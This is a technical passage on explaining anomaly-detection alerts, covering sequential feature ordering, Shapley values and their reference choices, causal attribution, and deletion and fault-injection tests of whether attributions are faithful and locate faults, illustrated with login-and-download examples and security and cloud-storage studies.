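The test's most serious limit is that it included only real anomalies, so an analyst who stopped early to call a case an anomaly could never be wrong. Someone who did this after seeing the first feature of every case would get the best possible score, one feature per case. If 9 of 109 alerts are real, the measure covers only those 9 and leaves out the 100 false alarms.

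Sequential explanations could do harm on those hundred false alerts. They show the most suspicious value first and let the analyst stop once she is convinced, but they have no rule for stopping when the case looks harmless. For the employee with the binders, the analyst would first see the number of pages. If that convinced her, she would accept the false alert faster than without an explanation. Siddiqui and colleagues did not report running their simulated analyst on false alerts, which would show how often this happens.

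The researchers acknowledge this gap, and the 2019 version describes what helping analysts clear normal cases would require. The aim would be exoneration, which means working out when further features are unlikely to raise more suspicion. For an account with forty features, the display might show the analyst that no feature after the third makes the day look stranger. They leave this for a separate study because it needs new methods and new ways to test them.

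Another difference is that the simulated analyst's random forests were trained on labelled examples of the very anomalies they had to recognise, while a human analyst may face a kind of attack she has never seen. But she can look beyond the features. None of the analysts interviewed for *PIXAL* (2022), a visual tool for investigating anomalies, felt comfortable reporting a detector's results without inspecting them first. A feature that is enough for a random forest to recognise an anomaly may only prompt such an analyst to open the logs.

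Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge that a different model of the analyst might give different results, and they list tests with human subjects as future work. Because experts are hard to recruit, the researchers suggest inventing a domain that ordinary people could learn quickly. Until someone runs such tests, the results support ordering features by marginal scores rather than dropout scores for real anomalies of the kinds in these data sets, but they don't show how many alerts a person would judge correctly.

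### Cutting the list to the top few

An alert display rarely has room for every feature, so designers shorten the list. For their larger data sets, Siddiqui and colleagues kept only the top 6 or 10 features. They reason that anomalies seldom involve many interacting features and that people find long lists hard to take in. A short list loses little when one extreme value is enough to identify the anomaly, as in most of the KDD-Cup attacks.

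Shortening an explanation can remove nearly all the evidence of an anomaly when the features matter only together. If the explanation of B were cut to one feature, it would show only "26 logins", which is unremarkable. When the number of pages printed is added to the record, the full anomaly score is 26.0, but the first two features in SeqMarg's order account for only 4.6. An analyst shown only those two would see slightly high values and have good reason to dismiss the alert, even though the full record is far more unusual.

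Listing a fixed number of features is therefore a poor rule. The display could instead add features until their joint score is close to the full anomaly score, showing the two scores side by side. For B, adding the second feature would raise the joint score from 2.0 to 23.5, so the analyst would also see that the combination of features mattered most.

A system at Microsoft came close to this. Siddiqui, Stokes and colleagues (2019) adapted SeqMarg to an isolation forest in *Detecting Cyber Attacks Using Anomaly Detection with Explanations and Expert Feedback*. To score a case on some of its features, their method follows the trees as usual at splits that use one of those features. At other splits, it follows both branches and averages the results, weighted by how many training cases went each way.

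Each alert listed three features, with the running score after each. One alert had an anomaly score of 0.839. Its first listed feature, 40 unsuccessful logons of a miscellaneous type, gave a score of 0.56. Adding 800 successful network logons raised the score to 0.70, and adding 120 interactive logons raised it to 0.77. An analyst can see that the three features explain much of the alert but not all of it. The researchers warn against reading the steps as shares of the total, because the score of a set of features is not the sum of their individual scores.

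### Feedback from analysts

If a detector keeps flagging harmless cases, a better explanation only helps the analyst dismiss the same kind of case again. *Incorporating Feedback into Tree-based Anomaly Detection* (Das, Wong and Fern, 2017) describes an isolation forest that learns from the analyst as she marks each alert as a real anomaly or a false positive. The forest adjusts its ranking so that she sees fewer false positives before the next real anomaly.

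The Microsoft system combined analyst feedback with explanations, using a method from *Feedback-Guided Anomaly Discovery via Online Optimization* (Siddiqui, Fern and colleagues, 2018). The method puts a weight on every node of every tree. All weights start at 1, which reproduces the original scores. When the analyst marks a case as a false positive, the method adjusts the weights so that this case and similar ones drop in the ranking. Confirming an attack moves similar cases up.

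The researchers tested the system on two weeks of activity from more than two million computers. They counted 23 kinds of event, such as failed logons and remote desktop connections, in half-hour windows, which produced about 300 million feature vectors. One professional analyst investigated about 20 alerts a week alongside normal work, and the system ignored any alert the analyst marked as unknown.

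| | Real attacks | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| First round, before feedback | 1 | 11 |
| After one update | 9 | 4 |
| After two updates | 20 | 0 |
| Second round, first batch | 0 | 10 |
| Second batch | 1 | 17 |
| Third batch | 2 | 23 |

All the attacks found in the round that scored 20 out of 20 were attempts to guess passwords for remote desktop access. The system had learned to find more of what the analyst had already confirmed. For the second round, the researchers returned to the original model and labelled these attacks as false positives so that it would detect something else. It then found three real attacks among 53 labelled cases and uncovered a new type of behaviour, port scanning.

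Feedback also changes what an attribution means. After two updates, a high score for failed logons reflects both how rare the number is and the analyst's earlier verdicts, much as a classifier's score reflects its training labels. This makes the score more relevant to known attacks, but if the analyst wrongly dismissed an attack, the detector will rank similar ones lower, where explanations can't draw attention to them.

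The trial cannot show whether the explanations helped, because nobody worked without them for comparison. The analyst also used much richer logs than the 23 counts. The only evidence for the explanations is that the listed features matched the attack in two examples of password guessing. *GLAD* (2018) also combines analyst feedback with explanations, which are intended mainly for checking whether the detectors work as expected. It leaves evaluating those explanations on real data to future work.

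## Shapley values and the choice of a normal reference

Marginal scores miss the broken relation in alert B, and dropout scores can miss two extreme values that carry the same information. Shapley values avoid both problems by measuring the effect of adding a feature to every possible set of other features. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised them in the early 1950s to divide a team's winnings fairly among its players. In an alert, the features are the players and the anomaly score is the winnings.

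### The formula

Imagine that the detector receives the features one at a time, in random order, and that each feature gets credit for the change in the anomaly score when it arrives. A feature's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. For a set $D$ of $d$ features, the value of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq D\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr],$$

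where $v(S)$ is the anomaly score when the detector has only the features in $S$. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in $S$ arrive before $i$.

Two features can arrive in only two orders, so the formula for logins shortens to

$$\phi_{\text{logins}}=\tfrac12\bigl[v(\text{logins})-v(\varnothing)\bigr]+\tfrac12\bigl[v(\text{both})-v(\text{downloads})\bigr].$$

If missing features are replaced with their values on the average day, alert B scores 1.0 with neither feature, 6.9 with either one and 23.5 with both. Each feature therefore adds 5.9 if it is included first and 16.6 if it is included second, so its Shapley value is the average of the two, about 11.3.

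Shapley values are the only division that meets four conditions. The contributions add up to the difference between the full score and the score with no features. Two features that always have the same effect get the same amount, and a feature that never changes the score gets nothing. If a score is the sum of two other scores, each feature's contribution is the sum of its contributions to those two. These conditions make the division fair, but they don't guarantee that the feature with the largest contribution is the one that went wrong.

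### The cost of exact values and how KernelSHAP reduces it

A case with $d$ features has $2^d$ subsets, and the exact formula needs a score for each. The 41 features of the KDD-Cup intrusion data have more than two trillion subsets. KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, scores only a sample of them. It then looks for contributions that reproduce the sampled scores as closely as possible by simple addition:

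$$\min_{\phi}\sum_{S}\pi(S)\Bigl(v(S)-v(\varnothing)-\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i\Bigr)^2,\qquad \pi(S)=\frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)}.$$

The weight $\pi(S)$ is largest for very small and very large subsets, which show most clearly what a feature does alone and what changes when it is missing. With four features, a subset of one or three gets a weight of 0.25 and a subset of two gets 0.125. The empty and full sets would have infinite weight, so the method makes the contributions match the scores of those two sets exactly. Including every subset in the sum would give the exact Shapley values. Lundberg and Lee recommend sampling $2d+2{,}048$ subsets, or 2,130 for 41 features.

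Even this can be too slow for a system that must decide on a payment within milliseconds. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) therefore trained a model to predict all of a case's Shapley values in one step. Using risk classifiers, including one for fraud, they compared eight versions of Shapley values that differed only in how they treated absent features.

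### What it means for a feature to be absent

The formula doesn't define $v(S)$ for a detector that needs every feature. An autoencoder cannot score a day without a download figure, and training a separate detector for every subset of features is unrealistic. Explanation methods therefore replace the missing features with normal values, called the reference, and measure each contribution against them. There are several ways to choose these values.

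The simplest reference is a fixed one, such as the average day. It is fast to compute, but Oliveira e Silva and colleagues note that the results depend heavily on which reference the designer picks. Some designers use zero. For this account, a day with no logins and no downloads is itself unusual, with an anomaly score of 14.2. Measured from zero, alert C's logins contribute 27.6 and its downloads −30.3, even though the downloads were exactly average, so an analyst could not make sense of these numbers.

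Marginal sampling instead fills in the missing values from random past days and averages the resulting scores. It doesn't check that these values fit the ones already present. To find the score for 900 MB alone, it combines the 900 MB with the logins of many ordinary days, most of which had far smaller downloads. An anomaly detector is designed to give such mismatched combinations high scores, so marginal sampling partly measures mismatches that it created.

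Conditional sampling draws the substitutes only from days that resemble the case in the features already present. For 900 MB, it would use days with about 34 logins. This respects the relation between the features, but the conditional distribution is hard to estimate when there are many features. *Shapley Values of Reconstruction Errors of PCA for Explaining Anomaly Detection* (Takeishi, 2019) computes it exactly for one type of detector, a probabilistic version of principal component analysis that supplies the distribution of any features given the others. The approach is less dependable for anomalies, because the detector may have seen hardly any days near 900 MB and has to extrapolate what is normal for them.

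A counterfactual reference uses cases on which the model gave a different result. One version changes the flagged case until the model's output reaches a chosen value, and another keeps only past cases whose outputs fall in a chosen range. The attribution then shows why the model flagged this case and not the reference cases. Restricting past cases to those the model didn't flag can change the reference considerably for a fraud classifier, but it removes very few cases for an anomaly detector trained on mostly normal data.

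The choice between marginal and conditional sampling is partly a choice of what to explain. Marginal sampling shows how the model responds to each input, even in combinations that never occur. Conditional sampling also reflects how features vary together in the data, so a feature can receive credit because it is related to another one. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues found that conditional values differed from the marginal ones and spread the credit over more features, but their analysts were no more accurate with one version than with another.

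### Filling the gaps with the most normal values

None of these references was designed for anomaly scores. Takeishi and Kawahara (2023), in *A Characteristic Function for Shapley-Value-Based Attribution of Anomaly Scores*, argue that a good reference should depend both on the case and on which of its features are absent. They set the absent features to whatever nearby values make the anomaly score as low as possible:

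$$v(S)=\min_{y}\; e(y)\quad\text{with } y_S=x_S \text{ and } y \text{ close to } x,$$

where $e$ is the anomaly score, $x$ is the case and $y$ is the altered copy. The result shows how much of the anomaly remains however favourably one fills in the rest. In practice, a penalty on the distance between $x$ and $y$ keeps the substitutes close to the original values.

Alert A is easy to work through without the penalty. With only its 900 MB present, the most favourable number of logins is 34.4, which brings the score down to 9.0. With only its 20 logins present, the most favourable download figure is 500 MB, and the score is 1.0, the same as with no features. Downloads therefore raise the score by 8.0 if they are added first and by 42.1 if they are added second, an average of 25.1. Logins raise it by 0 if they are added first and by 34.1 if they are added second, an average of 17.1.

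Each cell of the table gives the contribution of logins, then that of downloads:

| Absent features take | Alert A | Alert B | Alert C |
|---|---|---|---|
| The average day's values | 0 / 42.1 | 11.3 / 11.3 | 10.5 / 0 |
| Values from random days (marginal) | −0.5 / 41.6 | 10.8 / 10.8 | 10.0 / −0.5 |
| Values from similar days (conditional) | 16.6 / 24.6 | 10.8 / 10.8 | 5.8 / 3.8 |
| The most normal values (minimising) | 17.1 / 25.1 | 11.3 / 11.3 | 6.3 / 4.3 |

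For A, the average day as reference gives the clearer answer because it assigns the whole score to downloads, which an analyst would want to check first. The minimising definition gives logins 40% of the credit, although they were exactly average, because 20 logins are very few for a day with 900 MB of downloads.

Using the average day as the reference could completely mislead C. Suppose the download meter was stuck at 500 MB while the account really downloaded 680 MB, a normal amount for 28 logins. The meter's reading is exactly average, so downloads get no credit and logins get all of it. The minimising definition gives downloads some credit, 4.3, but still ranks logins first. Shapley values could rank downloads first here only if the reference made 500 MB alone look stranger than 28 logins alone. With two features, the difference between their Shapley values always equals $v(\text{logins})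 - v(\text{downloads})$, so the ranking depends only on how each looks alone.

All four definitions divide B equally. An analyst would see two contributions of about 11 and could reasonably conclude that both values were extreme, not that the relation between them broke.

The minimising definition also takes a lot of computation, because every subset needs its own search for the best substitutes. Takeishi and Kawahara therefore run the search only with no features fixed and with each single feature fixed, and average those results to fill in the missing features for larger subsets. This shortcut can change the scores. In A, it would replace the missing logins with a value halfway between 34.4 and the average, so logins would get 12.8 and downloads 29.3.

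### How the definitions compared in tests

Takeishi and Kawahara tested their method on six public data sets with between 6 and 274 features, covering thyroid disease, breast cancer, network attacks, lymph disease, musk molecules and heart arrhythmia. They trained four detectors on the normal cases in each data set, for 24 pairings of detector and data set. One detector was a mixture of Gaussians and the other three were based on autoencoders. To create anomalies whose cause was known, they took normal cases and shifted one randomly chosen feature by one to two standard deviations. In the lymph data, whose features are binary, they flipped one feature instead.

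Each method's score was its mean reciprocal rank, which is the average over all cases of 1 divided by the rank the method gave the altered feature. A method earns 1 for ranking that feature first, 1/2 for second and 1/4 for fourth.

| Method | What stands in for absent features | Median of 24 pairings | Lower quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeishi and Kawahara | Values that lower the anomaly score | 0.76 | 0.67 |
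| Weighted KernelSHAP | The 8 most similar normal cases | 0.72 | 0.47 |
| Integrated gradients | The average case | 0.69 | 0.27 |
| KernelSHAP | 8 typical cases, the same for every alert | 0.36 | 0.09 |

Integrated gradients, a method related to Shapley values, adds up a feature's effect along a straight path from the reference to the case. For alerts A, B and C, it gives the same results as Shapley values with the average day as the reference.

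The two KernelSHAP rows differ only in their reference cases, and the median doubled when the researchers replaced the fixed set with the alert's nearest neighbours. This is probably the most useful result in the study for designers who already use KernelSHAP, because the change needs no new method. But it requires keeping the training data, which Takeishi and Kawahara's method avoids. It also did not help on the lymph data, where both versions scored 0.08 with every detector.

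The advantage over simpler scores was smaller. Marginal scores and single-feature reconstruction errors were available for 12 of the 24 pairings, where their median was 0.73, compared with 0.78 for the new method. For the autoencoder, single-feature reconstruction errors did about as well as the new method on most data sets. The largest gain was for the Gaussian mixture on the musk data, which has 166 features. The new method scored 0.97 there, compared with 0.08 for marginal scores. Anyone explaining an autoencoder's alerts might therefore start with the single-feature reconstruction errors.

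These anomalies resemble alert A, where one value is wrong and the rest are sound. The researchers also altered more than one feature at a time and got similar overall results, but they changed each feature independently. The test therefore doesn't show how the methods would handle anomalies like alert B, where two values are each normal but contradict each other.

Nobody knew which features were responsible for the real anomalies, so Takeishi and Kawahara trained a classifier on labelled normal and anomalous cases and treated the feature with the largest KernelSHAP contribution as the correct answer. They kept only anomalies for which this feature contributed at least twice as much as the next, which left three usable data sets. Their method had a median score of 0.66, compared with 0.39 for both versions of KernelSHAP. On the musk data, however, their method scored between 0.01 and 0.14,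 although it had done well on the artificial anomalies, and they could not explain why. The test may be partly responsible, because a classifier can separate musk from other molecules by a feature that is not unusual enough to raise an anomaly score.

### When a healthy sensor gets the blame

Blum and colleagues examined a stricter use of Shapley values, in which a system labels a sensor faulty whenever its Shapley value exceeds a threshold. They scored each subset of sensors by the density of those sensors' readings alone. With two sensors, each sensor's Shapley value is then the average of its marginal and dropout scores.

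If the sensors are independent, computing Shapley values has no advantage over using marginal scores. The score of a group is then the sum of its members' individual scores, so a sensor adds the same amount to any group it joins. Its Shapley value therefore equals its marginal score, and the two tests make identical decisions. Blum and colleagues prove this and confirm it in simulations with 20 million samples each. In one setting, where an attack added 10 to a reading with a standard deviation of 2, both tests were wrong in 0.87% of cases. The marginal score needs one learned function, while the exact Shapley value needs about $2^N$ for $N$ sensors.

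When sensors are correlated, the Shapley test can flag a healthy sensor because another one was attacked. The researchers simulated two sensors with a correlation of 0.8 and attacked only the second, by adding a constant between 1 and 20 to its reading. As the constant grew, the probability that the Shapley test flagged the first sensor approached one. The single-feature test wrongly flagged the first sensor at the same rate regardless of the attack's size, since it uses only that sensor's own reading.

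In the running example, suppose logins are exactly average, at 20, and a fault pushes downloads steadily up. Under the minimising definition, the score for logins is 17.1 when downloads are four standard deviations out and 68.2 when they are eight, because 20 logins become more unusual relative to the number of downloads. As downloads keep rising, the score for logins will eventually exceed any fixed threshold.

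But the contribution of downloads grows just as fast, from 25.1 to 100.2, and logins keep the same 40% share. An analyst who compares the two numbers would still look at downloads first. The result is therefore mainly a problem for displays that mark every feature above a fixed cut-off as faulty, and less of a problem for ranked lists. With more than two features, though, the ranking may differ from how anomalous each feature looks on its own, so a ranked list may also be wrong.

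Fang and Blum (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of using the Shapley Value for Sensor Anomaly Localization*, show that the outcome also depends on the detector and the correlation between sensors. They replaced the anomaly score with the best possible classifier, which uses the distributions of readings with and without an attack. With independent sensors, the two tests were again identical. For two correlated sensors with a constant attack on the first, they prove that the Shapley test makes fewer errors than the single-feature test if the correlation is close enough to 1, and more if it is close enough to −1. Combining the tests can work better than using either alone. The earlier result is still closer to the situation of an unsupervised detector, which has no model of the attack.

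### Giving the combination its own score

One response to alert B is to stop forcing the whole score onto single features. *InstaSHAP* (2025) describes a Shapley value as the result of a simple division. Every set of features that interact has an effect of its own, and the Shapley value splits that effect evenly among the members. A display could leave it undivided. For two features, the interaction is what they add together beyond what they add separately:

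$$I=v(\text{both})-v(\text{logins})-v(\text{downloads})+v(\varnothing).$$

Under the minimising definition, the three alerts break down as follows:

| Alert | Logins alone | Downloads alone | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 8.0 | 34.1 |
| B | 1.1 | 1.1 | 20.3 |
| C | 2.0 | 0 | 8.5 |

B's explanation now accurately shows that neither value is remarkable on its own and that 90% of the score comes from the mismatch between them. An analyst who saw this would know to look into why a day with many logins had small downloads.

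An interaction can also be negative. On a day with 34 logins and 900 MB, the separate contributions are 6.1 and 8.0, and the interaction is −6.1. Both values are extreme, but they are consistent with each other, so the pair is less unusual than the sum of their separate contributions would indicate. *InstaSHAP* calls this redundancy and distinguishes it from synergy, where the features matter more together. An ordinary Shapley value can mix redundancy and synergy, so a moderate contribution may hide a large individual effect that redundancy has partly cancelled.

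Interaction scores still depend on the reference. When the average day replaces missing values, the interaction is zero for A and C, and even for B it accounts for less than half the score. Interaction scores also make the explanation longer, and a display could include only the strongest few, since fifty features have 19,600 three-way interactions alone. A large interaction between logins and downloads also doesn't show which of them is wrong.

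### Asking what would make the case normal

Idé and Abe (2023), in *Black-Box Anomaly Attribution*, object to Shapley values for a different reason. They consider systems that predict a quantity from other measurements and raise an alert when the observed value is far from the prediction. For example, a system might predict a building's energy use from outside temperature and humidity.

Suppose the model uses weather measurements to predict that a meter will show 100 kWh today. Shapley values assign each measurement a share of the difference between this prediction and a typical one. The shares are the same whether the meter shows 100 kWh or 180, although only 180 would be an anomaly. Using Shapley values to explain the gap between prediction and observation doesn't help, because the observed figure is the same in every term and cancels when the formula subtracts one term from another. Idé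 and Abe call this property "deviation-agnostic" and prove that it also holds for integrated gradients and for LIME, which fits a simple linear model around the case.

Their alternative, likelihood compensation, finds small corrections to the inputs that would make the observed output as likely as possible. If 180 kWh would be normal on a day five degrees colder, the temperature correction is minus five degrees. The corrections are in the same units as the measurements, so an engineer can check this one against the thermometer. The method only requires querying the model, which suits building managers who bought their model from a vendor and never saw its training data. Idé and Abe also tried the method on energy predictions for a real building and report that expert feedback confirmed it was useful.

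Their objection doesn't apply directly to anomaly detectors, because an anomaly score already measures how far a case departs from normal, so dividing the score explains the departure. The idea of corrections is still applicable, and it makes the ambiguity of alert C concrete. Removing 8 logins would lower C's score from 11.5 to 1.0, and adding 180 MB would lower it to 3.0. Both corrections make the day look ordinary, and the analyst can check each against the logs. But a method that chose the correction with the lowest score would remove the logins, which would be wrong if the download meter was stuck.

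Takeishi and Kawahara tested a similar method, which ranks features by how far each had to move to reach the nearest low-scoring point. On artificial anomalies, its median was 0.30, compared with 0.76 for their full method. On real anomalies, both methods had a median of 0.66, and the corrections scored about 0.64 on the musk data, where every other method failed. Because these results are so uneven, corrections are better as a second view of an alert than as a replacement for contributions.

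### Why the cause requires causal knowledge

Takeishi and Kawahara aim to explain the anomaly score, not to find what went wrong. They hold that locating the cause rigorously requires a physical or causal model of how the data arise, and they cite Budhathoki and colleagues (2022), who compute Shapley values from such a model. Most organisations don't have one, so Takeishi and Kawahara's method doesn't use one.

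The account's two features are enough to show what a causal model would add. Suppose the owner logs in to fetch files, so logins drive downloads. The number of logins should then be judged by itself, and downloads by whether they fit the number of logins. Now suppose that a backup program opens a new login for each batch of files it has to fetch. Downloads then drive logins, and the analyst should judge them the other way round. Splitting the anomaly score along these lines gives very different results (logins first, then downloads):

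| Alert | Logins drive downloads | Downloads drive logins | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 / 42.1 | 34.1 / 8.0 | 17.1 / 25.1 |
| B | 1.1 / 21.4 | 21.4 / 1.1 | 11.3 / 11.3 |
| C | 2.0 / 8.5 | 10.5 / 0 | 6.3 / 4.3 |

The last column matches the Shapley values under the minimising definition. Shapley values average over every order in which the features could be added, and with two features each order corresponds to one causal direction. Averaging is a reasonable compromise when nobody knows the direction. But if the analyst knows that people log in to fetch files, averaging ignores this, and in C it ranks the wrong feature first.

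The detector cannot determine the direction of causation. It learned that logins and downloads have a correlation of 0.9, and both causal explanations predict exactly that correlation. So does a third, in which the length of the working day drives both logins and downloads, and in that case neither split is right. More data of the same kind would only make the estimate of the correlation more precise. Determining the direction requires someone who knows how the account works, or an experiment such as switching off the backup program for a day.

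Even the right causal model shows only which relationship between the features did not hold. If logins drive downloads, C's score comes mostly from downloads that were too small for 28 logins. The analyst would still need other evidence to determine whether a faulty meter or an intruder was the cause.

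## Checking whether an attribution is correct

An attribution can be correct in three senses. It is faithful if it reflects what the detector computed. It localises the fault if it ranks the features where something went wrong above the others. It matches expert expectation if domain experts would have picked the same features. Each sense needs its own test, because an attribution often passes one and fails another. An attribution that passes all three may still not help analysts decide, and only experiments with people can show whether it does.

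Suppose again that alert C came from a stuck download meter. With the average day as the reference, an attribution that assigns the whole anomaly score to logins is faithful, because setting logins back to 20 lowers the score to that of an average day. A security expert might also expect logins to rank first. But the attribution fails on localisation because the download figure was at fault, and it leads the analyst to investigate logins instead.

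An explanation can also match what experts expect without being faithful to the detector. A program that listed failed logons first for every alert would often agree with security experts, even though it never queried the detector.

A faithful attribution can look absurd if the detector relies on an artefact, a pattern that comes from how the data were recorded and not from the activity itself. For *Detect, Explain, Interpret*, Stanzione, Barbe and colleagues (2026) deliberately crashed storage programs on a cluster of servers. In 16 of 46 experiments, the crash also set off a bug in the monitoring software, which then lost many of the server's measurements. A detector could flag the missing measurements, and a faithful attribution would rank them first, even though the original failure was in the storage program. An engineer who noticed this would learn that the detector might miss the same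 crash once someone fixed the bug.

### Deleting and inserting features

The usual way to test faithfulness is to change the features and measure how the score changes. In a deletion test, the tester replaces the top-ranked feature with a reference value, runs the detector again, and continues down the list. If the ranking is faithful, the score should fall quickly. An insertion test starts from the reference case and restores the real values in ranked order, and a faithful ranking should make the score rise quickly. The area under the resulting score curve summarises each test and should be small for deletion and large for insertion.

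For alert A, with the average day as the reference, replacing the 900 MB of downloads first lowers the score from 43.1 to 1.0. Replacing the logins first changes nothing, because they are already average. The average height of the deletion curve is 11.5 when downloads are replaced first and 32.6 when logins are, so the ranking with downloads on top does better on this test.

The result depends on the replacement values, though. The day with 34 logins and 900 MB of downloads scores 9.0. Replacing its logins with the average of 20 turns it into alert A and raises the score to 43.1, while replacing its downloads instead raises the score to 33.2. A tester might conclude that neither feature contributed, although both values were extreme. If the most normal substitutes are used, as in Takeishi and Kawahara's definition, the score stays at 9.0 when the logins are replaced and falls to 7.1 when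 the downloads are replaced.

An attribution has an advantage in any test that replaces feature values using the same reference as the attribution. Testers can guard against this by repeating the test with a second kind of replacement, and should also replace features in a random order for comparison. Even a clear pass shows only that the top features drove the score.

*PROVEX* (Dhanuka and Rastogi, 2025) reports a deletion test on KAIROS, a real anomaly detector that learns how programs, files and network connections on a computer normally interact. KAIROS predicts the type of each new event, such as a file read or a program start, and scores the event by how wrong the prediction was. The explanation ranks events instead of features. One explanation method, GraphMask, gives each event a weight between 0 and 1 by searching for a small set of events that preserves the anomaly score.

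The test case was an attack from a 2018 exercise by DARPA, the US military research agency, in which a web server started a command shell. Dhanuka and Rastogi removed one connection at a time and ran the detector again:

| Removed connection | GraphMask weight | Change in anomaly score | Still an alert? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web server to shell | 0.85 | −78% | No |
| Shell to a file in the temporary folder | 0.79 | −52% | No |
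| Shell to an outside address | 0.72 | −41% | No |
| Remote-login service to a log | 0.12 | −3% | Yes |
| Task scheduler to the temporary folder | 0.08 | −1% | Yes |

The weights and the drops are in the same order, so the ranking was faithful here. The three large drops add up to 171%, so they can't be shares of the alert. KAIROS scores each event based on earlier ones, so removing one event probably changes the scores of others.

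Dhanuka and Rastogi also tested whole sets of events chosen by another method, GNNExplainer. Removing the chosen events lowered the model's output by 0.82, while keeping only those events lowered it by 0.15. Both results are good, because the first drop should be large and the second small. They call the second measure "sufficiency", although elsewhere in the same paper a high sufficiency is the desired result.

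This test is a useful example of how to check faithfulness, but it is weak evidence for GraphMask. It covers one attack on one computer and includes no medium-weight connections. GraphMask looks for events that keep the anomaly score high, so it should do well in this kind of test. The two low-weight connections were routine background activity that most analysts would have ranked last anyway. A harder test would compare GraphMask with a simple ranking by each event's own anomaly score.

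The explanations were also faithful when the detector was wrong. After the attack, KAIROS flagged some rare but harmless events, and the explanations pointed to slightly unusual activity, such as atypical behavior by a maintenance process. These explanations would pass a deletion test even though the alerts were false.

### Planting faults in known places

Testing localisation requires cases whose faulty features are already known. The simplest way to create one is to change a single value in a normal record, as Takeishi and Kawahara did. But a real fault soon affects other measurements too, which this method doesn't reproduce.

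Stanzione and colleagues deliberately caused faults in a cloud storage system with three storage servers. Their benchmark contains 215 runs of the system, each lasting 18 hours with 171 measurements a minute. Nothing went wrong in 83 of the runs. In the other 132, the researchers disconnected disks, cut or slowed a server's network connection, or crashed storage programs. They labelled the measurements of the component they had targeted.

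The researchers tested 18 detectors and chose three strong ones. OmniAnomaly reconstructs the data, a convolutional neural network (CNN) predicts the next values, and KMeansAD measures distance from typical patterns. The researchers ranked the measurements by each detector's built-in feature scores and evaluated each ranking with NDCG, which is 1 if all the labelled measurements come first and lower the further down they appear.

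| Fault | Labelled measurements (average) | CNN | KMeansAD | OmniAnomaly | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One disk | 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Several disks at once | 12 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.08 |
| One server cut off | 47 | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| Slowly failing network | 47 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| Storage programs on one server | 47 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
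| Storage programs on several servers at once | 101 | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.57 |

No detector beat the random order by more than 0.03 on any type of fault, including three types not shown here. The higher scores in the last row mean little, because more than half of the measurements had the label.

These results don't show that the feature scores were unfaithful. When a server drops out, about a third of client requests fail, and after a disk fails, the system rebuilds the lost data on healthy disks. A detector may respond to these consequences, and its scores may accurately reflect that, but the labels cover only the component the researchers targeted. The labels are also coarse, because when a program crashes, all 47 of the server's measurements seem to be labeled, including the 28 for its disks.

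The benchmark covers one storage system, and Stanzione and colleagues left more refined attribution methods for later work, so Shapley values might do better. Still, its results give engineers a good reason not to assume that a detector that finds faults well can also show which part is broken. The researchers also gave five large language models the data in a single prompt and asked each for one affected measurement. The best model was right less than 5% of the time.

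### Two comparisons on network security data

Two studies compared LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT on network security data, but both used trained classifiers, not anomaly detectors. DeepLIFT compares a neural network's internal activity for the case being explained with its activity for a reference case, and traces the differences back to the inputs.

*Evaluating Explainable AI for Deep Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection System Alert Classification* (Kalakoti, Bahşi and colleagues, 2025) uses alerts from the security centre of Tallinn University of Technology. A rule-based system had produced them over 60 days in early 2022, and people had labelled groups of alerts as important or irrelevant. The researchers trained a neural network on a balanced sample, and it misclassified about 15 of 4,000 test cases. To measure faithfulness for 2,000 cases, they replaced random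 sets of features with baseline values and calculated the correlation between the attributions of the replaced features and the change in the network's output.

El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues used four public data sets and three types of classifier in *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026). They were concerned that explanation methods feed the classifier impossible records. For example, LIME might generate a connection whose average packet is longer than its longest one, or give TCP settings to traffic that doesn't use TCP. They therefore wrote "protocol-aware" versions of all four methods. Some repair the artificial records before the classifier scores them, and others use a real record, rather than all zeros, as the reference.

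They measured faithfulness by replacing the top-ranked features with their means and correlating the size of the attributions with the fall in the classifier's score. The table gives their results for neural networks, averaged over the four data sets:

| Method | Kalakoti and colleagues | El-Mahmoud and colleagues, standard | El-Mahmoud and colleagues, protocol-aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
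| LIME | 0.42 | 0.28 | −0.07 |
| SHAP | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.18 | 0.57 | 0.43 |

DeepLIFT was the most faithful method on the Tallinn alerts but came third among the standard methods in the other study. Integrated gradients ranked second in that study, after coming last on the Tallinn alerts. The studies used different data, networks and replacement procedures, so neither shows which method is best in general. An organisation would have to run the test on its own detector to find out which method is most faithful there.

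Respecting the network rules did not reliably improve faithfulness. LIME's correlation changed sign in 5 of the 12 combinations of data set and classifier. It fell for neural networks but rose from 0.38 to 0.49 for random forests. This may be partly because the faithfulness test replaces features with their means, which can itself produce impossible records. El-Mahmoud and colleagues didn't count how often the standard methods broke the rules, so they can't separate the effect of removing impossible records from the effect of their other changes.

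The audit also includes a localisation test. The researchers altered records to fool the neural network, fixed any rule violations, and checked whether the attributions ranked the altered features highly.

| Method | Faithfulness | Top-ranked feature was an altered one | Mean rank of altered features |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.63 | 0% | 123 |
| Protocol-aware SHAP | 0.62 | 4% | 88 |
| LIME | 0.28 | 6% | 73 |
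| Protocol-aware LIME | −0.07 | 15% | 41 |

Of the four methods, the most faithful was the worst at finding the altered features (localisation), and the least faithful was the best. This shows that a good result on either faithfulness or localisation is a poor substitute for testing the other. With so few methods and no margins of error, it doesn't establish that the two conflict in general.

### Small changes and repeated runs

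An analyst who opens the same alert twice should see the same explanation. Testers check this by rerunning the method with different random seeds and comparing the top features. They also alter the case slightly, keeping the detector's output about the same, and measure how much the attribution changes.

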